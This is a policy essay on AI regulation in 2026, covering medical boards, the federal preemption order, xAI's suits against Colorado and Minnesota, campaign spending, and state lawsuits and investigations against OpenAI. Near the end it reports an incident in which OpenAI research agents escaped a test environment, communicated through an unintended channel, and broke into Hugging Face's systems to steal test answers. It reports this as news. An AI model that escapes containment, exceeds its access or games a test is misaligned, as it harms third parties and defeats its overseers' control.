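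A state medical board can often make rules for its licensees. Sherman (2026), a lawyer at the FSMB giving personal views in the slides *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, tells boards that they have authority over the licensed person, and that whether they have authority over the tool "is a statutory question". A board that made a rule for OpenAI could expect a lawsuit over whether it had the power to do so.

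The claim that regulators choose guidance over binding rules is much stronger for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which has wide powers to make rules for financial firms and has said it won't write special ones for AI. Such rules would still mostly apply to banks that buy AI, not to the developers that sell it.

#### What guidance can change

Guidance can affect a lawsuit even if no regulator enforces it. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and the advice of a professional body is evidence of what careful people do. If a doctor follows a chatbot's advice without thinking and the patient is injured, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the FSMB's document. Similarly, under the ABA's model rules, breaking a rule may be evidence that a lawyer fell below the proper standard.

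This reply works well for doctors and lawyers, but much less well for developers. An injured patient could cite the FSMB's request for auditable tools, and the developer would answer that a federation of medical boards has no standing to set engineering standards. The developer might even defend itself by citing the guidance, which makes the doctor ultimately responsible. In slides for its medical board, the State of Utah listed liability and any AI standard of care among the matters that "remain unsettled".

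The second premise is mostly right. Guidance for professionals may make them more careful customers, but nearly all of it requires no action from developers.

#### Motives and the risk of acting early

A regulator's reasons for choosing guidance are hard to verify. The FSMB's 2024 guidance said that boards should avoid regulating matters outside their purview and that rules for specific uses of AI would fall behind the technology, but a timid regulator might say the same. However, Mark Woodland, who chaired the committee that wrote the guidance, was from Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine, which sued Character.AI two years later. At least in that state, cautious guidance didn't stop a board from testing how far its law reached.

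The worry about early rules is also reasonable in itself. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI. He asked at a conference whether a sepsis algorithm should be 95%, 80% or 70% accurate, and said that nobody knows. A board that had put one of those numbers into a rule in 2024 would have been guessing, and hospitals might have spent years designing systems to meet it.

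Regulators can write many useful rules without deciding how well an AI system must perform. A chatbot shouldn't claim a medical licence it doesn't have, however accurate its diagnoses are, and a company can keep records of what its system told a patient. Uncertainty about performance is a poor reason to delay rules on honesty or record-keeping. Public Citizen has sent a letter asking boards to require such records. Legislatures in 22 states had already passed 33 laws on AI in healthcare by the end of July 2026, according to Tanner.

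Guidance also goes out of date. The FSMB's 2024 document treats AI mainly as support for a doctor who makes the decision. Less than two years later, Utah approved the Doctronic pilot, whose later phases were meant to go beyond that role. The bodies that issue guidance have not been especially quick to revise it, though quick revision is supposed to be its advantage. In May 2026 the FSMB set up a group to write recommendations or model guidelines on AI that works with little or no supervision (the FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026)). The group's report is due in April 2027, three years after the earlier document. California's bar took two and a half years to update its November 2023 guidance, and did so after the state's supreme court told it to consider AI agents.

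Some of this delay probably reflects limited capacity rather than fear. Sherman describes a review of public minutes from 63 medical boards, which found that 24 had put AI on their agendas since 2023. Most of those 24 had got no further than awareness, so they had not discussed AI enough to have backed away from regulating it.

### When persuasion works

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) why a sensible regulator may still start with guidance. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, the regulator uses persuasion, because it takes few resources and many companies want to obey the law. If a company refuses, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. If the company then cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

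Regulators get most compliance through advice, but only because penalties back it up. Suppose following a regulator's advice would cost a developer $500,000. If ignoring it carries a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $100,000, and a company that cares only about money will ignore the advice. At a 60% chance, the expected penalty is $600,000 and the company will comply, perhaps without the regulator imposing a fine. Some companies would follow good advice anyway, to protect their reputation or because they agree with it. A regulator can't tell in advance which companies these are, so it needs the penalty for the others.

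A medical board has a nearly complete range of escalating measures for doctors, from advice to the loss of a licence. For an AI developer, it has advice and lawsuits, with very little in between and no licence to revoke. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator with only drastic sanctions will seldom use them, and that companies will notice. The board's advice to a developer is therefore much weaker than the same advice to a doctor.

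The ICO is better placed, because its power to fine companies doesn't depend on a licence. In 2023 it sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice over My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Snap did a more thorough assessment of the risks to children, and the ICO closed the case in 2024 without a penalty. Companies that make AI recruitment tools have also agreed to ICO audits. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and Bird & Bird report that the companies accepted all of them. The companies may not have carried them all out, but they knew that the ICO could also investigate them.

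Snap is a deployer, and the recruitment companies are not frontier developers. A better test of how frontier developers respond to guidance is the ICO's plan to obtain assurances from the developers of general-purpose models that they protect the personal data they train on. The ICO has said it will act if unlawful training creates risks. Whether developers take the request seriously will depend on how likely they think the ICO is to act.

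Some lawyers still file invented cases despite the penalties. California's bar gave the continuing appearance of fake citations as a reason for its proposed amendments. The threat of discipline is real, since a State Bar judge recently refused to refer a lawyer accused of using fake citations to an alternative discipline programme (Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*). But the bar expected more than 24,000 complaints of all kinds in the 2026 fiscal year, while the number of staff handling them was falling, so a careless lawyer may reasonably doubt that the bar will get to her case.

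### The missing evidence

Very few studies, if any, have measured whether guidance on AI changed what professionals or developers do. Continuing fake citations don't show that guidance failed, because lawyers' use of AI grew over the same period and there might have been many more fake citations without the guidance. The ICO's audits count the changes organisations promised to make, without measuring whether they made them. Surveys of doctors show how many use AI, but not whether the FSMB's guidance led them to check its answers more carefully.

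A researcher could do better by using existing records to count fabricated citations in each state's court filings before and after its state bar issued an opinion. Because the bars issued their opinions at different times, the researcher could compare the change with that in states that had not yet issued one. The researcher would also have to account for judges and opponents having become better at spotting fakes.

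The closest good evidence comes from tax. In the 1990s Minnesota's revenue department sent randomly chosen taxpayers different letters before they filed their returns. Marsha Blumenthal, Charles Christian and Joel Slemrod found that letters appealing to conscience had little or no effect. A letter warning that officials would closely examine the return led people on low and middle incomes to report more, but people on high incomes who got it reported less tax than similar people who didn't. Rich taxpayers often have professional advisers, though not as good as a frontier developer's, and the researchers suggested that these taxpayers may treat an audit as a negotiation and start with a low offer.

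## Political pressure on regulators

Companies take guidance more seriously when they expect penalties to follow, and politicians can make penalties less likely. They have five main ways to do this, which affect different terms of the enforcement calculation: the chance of winning (p), the benefit of a win (B), the cost of the case (c) and the expected retaliation (R).

| Form of pressure | What happens | Effect on the calculation |
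|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Federal law displaces the state law a regulator relies on | p falls to almost nothing for cases under that law |
| Threats to funding | A higher government threatens to withhold grants | R rises |
| Lawsuits by a higher government | Government lawyers attack the state's law in court | c rises, and p may fall |
| Appointments and removals | Politicians replace the people who decide, or might | R rises for each member personally, and a successor may put a lower value on B |
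| Duties to promote growth | The regulator has to weigh lost investment against the harm it prevents | B falls |

The small licensing board in the earlier example had a case with an 80% chance of success, an expected benefit of $1.6 million and expected costs of $1 million. Suppose federal lawyers join the company's side, which adds $200,000 to the board's legal bill, and a threat to the state's grants adds $500,000 to R. The expected costs rise to $1.7 million, which is more than the expected benefit. Because the threat is real, the board should drop the case even though it would probably win, and its members wouldn't be timid for doing so.

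### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. It tells the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The Commerce Department must publish a list of onerous state laws within 90 days, and two other federal agencies must consider whether federal rules on disclosure and deception override state ones. The order doesn't cancel any state law, because a president can't do that alone.

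The order also threatens states' funding. States on the Commerce Department's list are to lose access to part of the money in a federal broadband programme, and federal agencies must consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state that already has an offending law could keep it, but might have to sign a binding agreement that its regulator will not enforce it while the state receives the grant.

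Practitioners' fees pay for a medical board, so it wouldn't lose any of its own money if the grants were cut. The governor would lose the grants, and in Pennsylvania the governor also appoints most of the board. The governor's office would therefore probably respond to the threat by asking the board to leave a case alone, and outsiders might never hear about the request.

In the legislation that officials are to recommend to Congress, the order protects state laws on child safety, on AI infrastructure such as data centres, and on a state's own purchase and use of AI. This protection doesn't extend to the task force or the grants, and it doesn't cover professional licensing. The order doesn't define "state AI law". Pennsylvania's old medical practice act probably isn't one, but California's ban on chatbots that pose as clinicians could well be.

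### What the task force has filed

The attorney general created the task force in a memo of 9 January 2026 (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that the task force doesn't change what companies must do until a court grants an injunction. The law firm also thinks the Commerce Department must refer a law to the task force before the task force can challenge it, but the order allows challenges to laws that aren't on the department's list. The department appears to have missed its 11 March deadline for that list, since Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still described it as due in late April.

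The Justice Department has sided with a company against a state in at least two cases, in Colorado and Minnesota. Both times it supported a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already filed. xAI, which trains the Grok models, is a frontier developer, so these cases test a state's strength more directly than Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI does.

There is less evidence of action on funding. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in June, found no indication that the White House had withheld money or gone to court against a state's AI law. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the Colorado case, which the department had moved to join seven weeks earlier, unless joining a company's lawsuit doesn't count as going to court.

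#### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state law on AI and the only one the order singled out for criticism. It required developers and deployers to guard against discrimination by AI systems used to make decisions such as who gets a mortgage or a job. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the Act was due to take effect. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company argued that the Act compelled speech, regulated businesses outside Colorado, was too vague and denied equal protection.

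The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that Colorado's AI law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says this appears to be the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. The department's announcement quotes the heads of two of its ordinary divisions and doesn't mention the task force.

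Three days later, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The legislature passed a replacement on 9 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. From January 2027, companies that use automated tools in important decisions about people must disclose this, explain unfavourable outcomes, and offer corrections and human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. The privacy group EPIC complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that it exempts many of the industries most likely to use such tools.

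Federal pressure may not fully explain the Colorado legislature's vote, although it came fifteen days after the federal filing. Polis had wanted revisions since 2024, according to the National Law Review. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that legislators had also been trying to amend the Act for two years and three sessions. Nor is the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, easily intimidated by the federal government. The Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado* counts 80 lawsuits against the Trump administration that he had filed or joined by September 2026.

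The lawsuit and the approaching deadline probably pushed legislators into a compromise they had failed to reach before, and may also have weakened the side that wanted to keep the duty to prevent discrimination. It is hard to tell how much the Justice Department added to the pressure xAI had already created.

Repealing the Act didn't end the dispute. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the administration's July proposal against state AI laws still cited the Act. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended while Weiser's office prepared rules for the new law.

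#### Minnesota's defence

In May 2026, Minnesota banned AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for an emergency order two days later, just before the law took effect. Minnesota has kept the law so far.

In August the Justice Department backed the company in a statement of interest, which lets the federal government comment on a case without joining it. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department invoked the December order and warned states not to hinder national security. The department also argued that the ban was broader than federal law, since it would cover a generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. Minnesota replied by citing Grok's record of producing sexual images of people without their consent. The Center for Countering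 Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. It was strange for the department to oppose Minnesota, since the White House had said it wouldn't target state laws that protect children.

On 4 September, the judge refused to block Minnesota's law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and faced no irreparable harm. The judge didn't consider whether the law violates the First Amendment, and xAI has appealed. Federal support for xAI gave Minnesota more arguments to answer, but it hasn't yet visibly lowered the state's chance of winning.

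### Money in elections

AI companies and their investors also pressure the politicians who write regulators' laws and set their budgets. Their largest political group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state legislature and was running for Congress.

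Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026. Spread evenly across 100 races, that would be $650,000 per race, which is more than many candidates for a state legislature spend in total. The industry isn't united, though. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. These figures date from early in the election year, so the final totals are probably higher.

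Medical board members aren't elected, so campaign money affects them only through governors and legislators. It could directly affect California's insurance commissioner and most state attorneys general, who are elected. A group may not have to spend much in a race, since a candidate who has seen what happened to Bores can guess what would probably follow from sponsoring a similar bill. But a legislator who votes against an AI bill may already agree with the donors, and the spending totals can't show whether the money influenced the vote.

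### Growth and the removal of a chair in Britain

British ministers have relied more on growth duties and appointments. Since 2017, the law has required many regulators to consider economic growth in their decisions, and the government extended this duty to Ofcom in 2024. In January 2026, it wrote to 19 regulators asking for their plans to support AI adoption.

A letter like this does not change anyone's legal powers, but a regulator can tell from it which achievements ministers want to read about. Officials who have to report on AI adoption every year may come to see an investigation as a failure. Ofcom's June 2026 plan, with its stated bias against intervention, is consistent with that concern. But Ofcom also opened its investigation over Grok in the same month as the letter, while ministers were publicly urging it to act quickly. The government wanted both wider AI adoption and action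 against sexualised images, so the political pressure on Ofcom went in both directions.

In January 2025 ministers replaced Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, made clear that the government wanted someone who shared its approach to growth. The head of any British regulator can now see that ministers are willing to replace a chair over strategy.

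Bokkerink's removal doesn't explain most of the authority's caution over AI. Of its four decisions that it lacked jurisdiction over AI partnerships, three date from 2024, when he was still chair. Only the decision on Microsoft and OpenAI came afterwards, in March 2025, and it might have been the same under him. The authority also continued to act against large technology companies under Gurr. In October 2025, it gave Google a special legal status in search, which allows the authority to impose conduct rules on the company. The removal may have prevented cases that never became public, but the known cases don't show that the authority became much less willing to act.

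### Whether pressure stops states from acting

A study from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, comes closest to separating a lack of means from a lack of will. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 AI bills introduced in the 50 states up to October 2025. They compared states on five conditions: the age of the population, income per person, success in reducing poverty, the governor's party and how the state usually votes. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with a result instead of estimating each condition's effect separately.

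Two combinations of state characteristics were associated with many bills: a young population in a Democratic-leaning state, and high income with a Democratic governor. New York, California and Illinois fit both. States tended to have few bills if they had a Republican-leaning electorate, an old population with low income, or an old population with a Republican governor. For bills on AI governance, every combination associated with high activity included high income.

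Denford and colleagues conclude that states face both material and ideological barriers, and that political preference can outweigh the ability to act. This fits an earlier finding by Chinnu Paranandi and co-authors, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*, that party and institutional capacity both shape state AI policy.

These results provide little evidence about pressure, however. A Republican legislature that dislikes regulation may introduce few AI bills without anyone threatening it, and all 385 bills came before the December order. The study also counts proposed bills and doesn't measure enforcement by regulators. Five conditions that are each high or low make 32 possible combinations, so with only 50 states, many combinations would have one state or none. Langehennig and Roney warn in *Regulate, Promote, or Study* that most counts of state AI bills don't account for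 what the bills would do.

A companion study, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), looked at which bills became law. Of 114 bills on responsible governance, 44 (39%) passed, compared with about 16% of bills on transparency. Rich states had more failed bills and higher failure rates, which complicates the idea that wealth makes regulation easier. The researchers suspect that powerful technology companies slow bills down in rich Democratic states, but they call this speculation and had no measure of lobbying.

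*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reports interviews with people involved in North Carolina's AI policy about what had held it back. They often mentioned a lack of capacity, and one named litigation as one of "the two big challenges". State officials can create inventories of AI systems and oversight teams on their own authority, but enforcement against companies requires a new law. Two bills with enforcement provisions have remained in committee without a vote. The threat of lawsuits might have helped stall them, though bills get stuck in committee for many other reasons.

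#### Laws passed despite the order

The December order does not appear to have deterred state legislators from introducing AI bills. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports that legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and that 38 states passed roughly 100 laws. By June 2026, legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more bills than in the previous year, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press.

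New York adopted the final version of the RAISE Act three months after the order. Illinois passed a similar law almost unanimously, adding a requirement for independent audits, and Governor JB Pritzker had signed it by early July (NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026)). The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threat, saying "we're pretty independent". Both laws apply to frontier developers.

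Pressure may have changed the content of state laws more than their number. ABC News reports that legislators have moved from broad measures, such as holding developers accountable for bias, to narrower ones on chatbots and catastrophic risk. Colorado did the same. But well before the order, governors had vetoed or delayed several broad bills they thought were too hard on the industry.

State attorneys general have also continued to pursue frontier developers. A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June, while the White House was discussing preemption with Congress. Eight states sued the company in October. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, sees attorneys general as newly willing to act quickly against AI developers.

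Most attorneys general are elected politicians with their own staff of lawyers, and a fight with the federal government or a technology company can help their careers. For them, R may even be negative. Medical board members don't have this incentive, and there is hardly any evidence of how federal pressure has affected their boards. Pennsylvania's board sued Character.AI five months after the order, with the governor's open support. But the defendant was a smaller company, and the board relied on an old licensing law that the administration has shown no interest in attacking.

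### Mixed signals from Washington

The federal government has intervened against a frontier developer more drastically than any state has. On 12 June 2026, the same day as the states' subpoena to OpenAI, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, but an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

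President Trump's statements about AI changed repeatedly in the autumn. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

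The Justice Department now has one task force for challenging state AI laws and another for policing the misuse of AI. The second coordinates the department's own criminal and civil cases (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). A state regulator therefore has little basis for estimating R. The federal government might help with a case about fraud or children but oppose one about biased hiring software, and Minnesota's experience suggests that even this rule of thumb is unreliable.

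### The case for one federal regime

Supporters of preemption have serious arguments that even people who favor regulation could accept. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that "fifty states [are] going in fifty different directions", as quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*. Suppose following one state's rules costs a company $100,000 a year, mostly for lawyers and paperwork. Following fifty sets of rules would then cost $5 million. A frontier developer with $500 million in revenue could pay that with 1% of its revenue, but it would bankrupt a start-up with revenue of $3 million. A patchwork of state rules could therefore protect the largest companies from competition.

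AI models also have a national market. A developer can't sensibly train a separate model for each state, so it will tend to build one that meets the strictest state's rules. If that state were California, people in Ohio would use a model shaped by California legislators, whom they can't vote out.

The shortage of experts may be the best argument for a single federal office. In the earlier example, a small New York office needed 6,000 hours a year to read thirty transparency reports closely. If all fifty states read the same reports this closely, it would take 300,000 hours. One federal office could read them once and use the time saved to test models. That office would also be harder to intimidate, because a developer can threaten to leave Colorado much more easily than the United States.

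These arguments support a capable federal regulator, which the December order doesn't create. The order attacks state laws before any national standard exists, so if its lawsuits succeed, there could be no rules at all in the meantime. The patchwork is also less severe than the number of bills suggests. The Institute for Family Studies disputes the claim that states are heading in fifty directions, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois closely resemble each other. With a single federal office, no state can step in if that office is timid or captured.

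The case for uniform national rules is much stronger for testing AI models than for deciding who may give medical advice. States have licensed doctors separately for more than a century, and each already has a board to do it. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that partly follows this division. The bill would require large developers to disclose and reduce catastrophic risks, and would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. New York's office for frontier AI could lose most of its work under such a law, while a medical board could probably still sue over a chatbot's false licence number.

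The draft met strong criticism from both parties in June 2026. The Senate had rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reports that by June the White House was offering to support a child safety law in return for limits on state AI regulation, but the negotiators had not yet produced a text.

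## Pooling staff, evidence and cases

Regulators can get some of the savings of a single federal office without waiting for Congress if they pool their staff, evidence, tools or lawsuits. They have four main ways to do this, and each requires them to give up some control.

| Form of pooling | Main example | What it saves | What each member gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint lawsuits | Eight states' suits against OpenAI | Repeated research and drafting | Some choice over timing and arguments |
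| Shared information | A plan to circulate New York's frontier safety reports | Repeated demands for the same documents | Control over who sees its files |
| Shared experts | Britain's forum of four digital regulators | Repeated hiring and training | First call on its own specialists |
| Merger under one agency | California's new consumer agency | Overlapping investigations | Some of its independence |

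The case for pooling assumes that regulators can split their costs, that evidence one regulator gathers is useful to others, and that each regulator contributes instead of waiting for others to do the work.

### Eight lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Although the suits are legally separate, they share counsel and contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

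The states accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, and of designing it to be so agreeable that people would trust it too much. They say the chatbot reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the complaints share a still limited set of evidence, such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts.

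Each office then adds claims under its own state's law. Arkansas invokes a state law on children's online privacy and alleges negligence. Montana uses its privacy law to accuse OpenAI of collecting minors' data and people's precise locations without consent. Iowa stresses harm to older residents, which can raise the penalties.

Arizona's complaint may matter most to licensing boards. It claims, among other things, that OpenAI acted unfairly by offering "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice. Arizona can make this claim under consumer protection law without proving that ChatGPT practised medicine or pretended to be a doctor, the hard questions under a medical practice act. If a court accepts the claim, an ordinary answer about ibuprofen could be unlawful even if the chatbot never claimed a licence. The court would probably still want proof that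 such answers hurt people, and might weigh the harm against the value of cheap advice.

The states want civil penalties, the deletion of some data and changes to ChatGPT. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A state judge may well hesitate to issue such an order in a consumer protection case, because it would govern research done far outside the state.

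OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". In court, it will probably argue that ChatGPT's output is protected speech and that the people who came to harm were in crisis before they used the chatbot.

#### What the states save by working together

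The attorneys general had reasons to file separately, Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. Iowa's Brenna Bird said each of them could use their own state's consumer fraud law, but also that "there is power in numbers" against a company as large as OpenAI. Nebraska's Mike Hilgers wanted Nebraska parents on the jury.

Sharing a case can make it worth bringing for a regulator that could not justify it alone. The small licensing board in the earlier example was right not to sue, because its expected costs of $1.3 million exceeded its expected benefit of $1.2 million. Suppose it joins seven other boards with similar cases, and half of its $400,000 legal bill is for research that all eight can use. Its share of that research falls from $200,000 to $25,000, which brings its expected costs down to $1.125 million, less than the expected benefit. Retaliation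 may also become less likely, since a company can threaten to cancel a data centre in one state more easily than in eight.

Pooling doesn't reduce the other half of the bill, because each board still needs lawyers who know the local courts and witnesses who can describe local injuries. The company saves money too, because OpenAI's lawyers can adapt a free speech brief written for Iowa to Montana at little cost.

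Separate suits also limit the damage from a defeat, because a ruling in Iowa doesn't bind a court in Montana. If each of the eight suits had a 30% chance of success and the results were independent, the chance of at least one win would be 94%. The real chance is lower because the suits share much of their evidence, so a weakness in one is probably a weakness in all, and because a company that wins the first ruling will cite it in the other seven cases.

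#### How far the evidence travels

Evidence about how OpenAI designed and tested ChatGPT is as useful in Nebraska as in Arizona, because people in both states use the same product. Legal arguments are also fairly easy to reuse. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer and privacy laws. Proof of injury is harder to reuse, since a Nebraska jury will want to hear about people in Nebraska. Courts also often restrict how a party may use confidential documents from the other side, so a state may need a judge's permission to share them with another state.

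The states' experience with Meta suggests that this approach can work against a very rich company. New Mexico won $942 million in penalties and other relief after telling a jury that Meta had misled the public about children's safety. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $18 billion with nearly every state and promised stronger protections for children. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. But only eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, compared with the 42 who took part in the litigation against Meta that began in 2023.

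Other states have sued OpenAI on their own. Florida did so in June, and California followed in November, alleging that the company is a public nuisance and made deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) unofficially counts around 80 injury suits and state suits in the United States. The count is rough, and the site's list of state cases wrongly includes Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI. But even a frontier developer's legal department has to divide its attention when it faces dozens of cases.

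Attorneys general have their own trial lawyers and broad consumer protection laws to enforce, and medical boards usually have neither. A board's doctors could still help with a case by telling the lawyers which of ChatGPT's answers were dangerous and which were merely clumsy, and the attorney general would bear the cost and political risk of the suit.

### Joint letters and a joint investigation

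Attorneys general had been writing to AI companies together for more than a year before these suits. In August 2025, 44 of them warned 12 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). That December, a bipartisan group wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others to ask for better safeguards. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI do more to stop people making sexual images of others with Grok.

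Letters like these have about as much legal force as guidance. No court will penalise a company just for ignoring one, though the company will find it harder to say later that it didn't know about the problem.

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues sent OpenAI a letter that was more like the opening of a lawsuit. In July, an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test it was taking. OpenAI discovered that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the break-in and reported it to the FBI. The attorneys general told OpenAI to keep 11 categories of records, not to punish whistleblowers, and to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking.

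The letter's fifteen signers couldn't use it to force OpenAI to stop the tests. Their demand for records was stronger, because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence when it has reason to expect a lawsuit. Six of the signers sued ten weeks later. Arizona and West Virginia, which hadn't signed, sued with them, and Arizona accuses OpenAI of hiding from consumers its failures to contain its agents. Arizona's claim is a small example of how states can use the same evidence, since Hugging Face's technical report on the break-in was public.

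In June, 42 attorneys general also began a joint investigation of OpenAI, days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). New York served the subpoena, which covers advertising, user data and protections for minors, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. Because there is one subpoena, the other 41 offices don't have to write their own, and the company can answer the questions once. But those offices depend on which questions New York asks and how hard it presses for answers.

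Fewer attorneys general take part as the work gets harder. Forty-four signed a letter about children, and eight sued in October. Most offices may have been waiting for others to take the risk, though some may sensibly want to see the documents from the joint investigation before they sue. Party politics also plays a part. All fifteen signers of the August letter were Republicans, and Democrats joined the larger and earlier efforts.

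### Passing New York's safety reports to other states

Some of the most useful evidence about frontier models is secret. New York's office for frontier AI will receive summaries of the risks from models that developers use only internally. These summaries matter because a state that could examine only public chatbots would not have seen the main model involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the agents in that attack were instances of a research model that OpenAI had not released. They were supposed to stay isolated from each other, but they found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet.

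Narayan proposed in September that New York send such reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. State bank supervisors jointly run one such platform, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, and use it to keep records on mortgage lenders and other firms.

After a developer files its quarterly summary with New York, the office would check which parts it may lawfully share, remove details that would help a hacker, and put the rest on the platform, where only named officials in participating states could open it. Those officials would compare the summary with what the developer has told them or the public, and send any questions to New York or the developer.

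The proposal is attractive because the legislature would not have to act. Bank supervisors routinely exchange confidential findings about firms that operate in several states, and New York's AI office is part of a department that supervises banks. The SAFE Act, a 2008 federal law, also keeps confidentiality rules in force when information enters the licensing system, and lets financial regulators share it without losing legal privilege. New York would have to argue that these arrangements cover reports on AI models, although nobody had such reports in mind when setting them up. A cautious office might first adopt a rule stating that the arrangements apply.

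The SAFE Act's protection is also limited to officials who oversee mortgages or financial services, so it probably wouldn't cover a medical board. California would otherwise be New York's most useful partner, but the protection might not cover it either, because California's frontier law sends developers' reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't regulate finance.

The summaries are exempt from New York's public records law, but that exemption doesn't apply in Ohio. If a journalist asked an Ohio agency for its copy, Ohio law would determine whether the agency had to release it, unless a federal protection applied. New York should check each state's law before giving that state access, because one disclosure could make developers write much vaguer summaries for everyone.

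A state that receives a summary also needs a law that covers what the summary shows. If it showed that a developer had lied to the public about safety, the state's attorney general could bring a consumer protection case. If it showed only that an internal model was dangerous, most states could do little except warn New York or federal officials.

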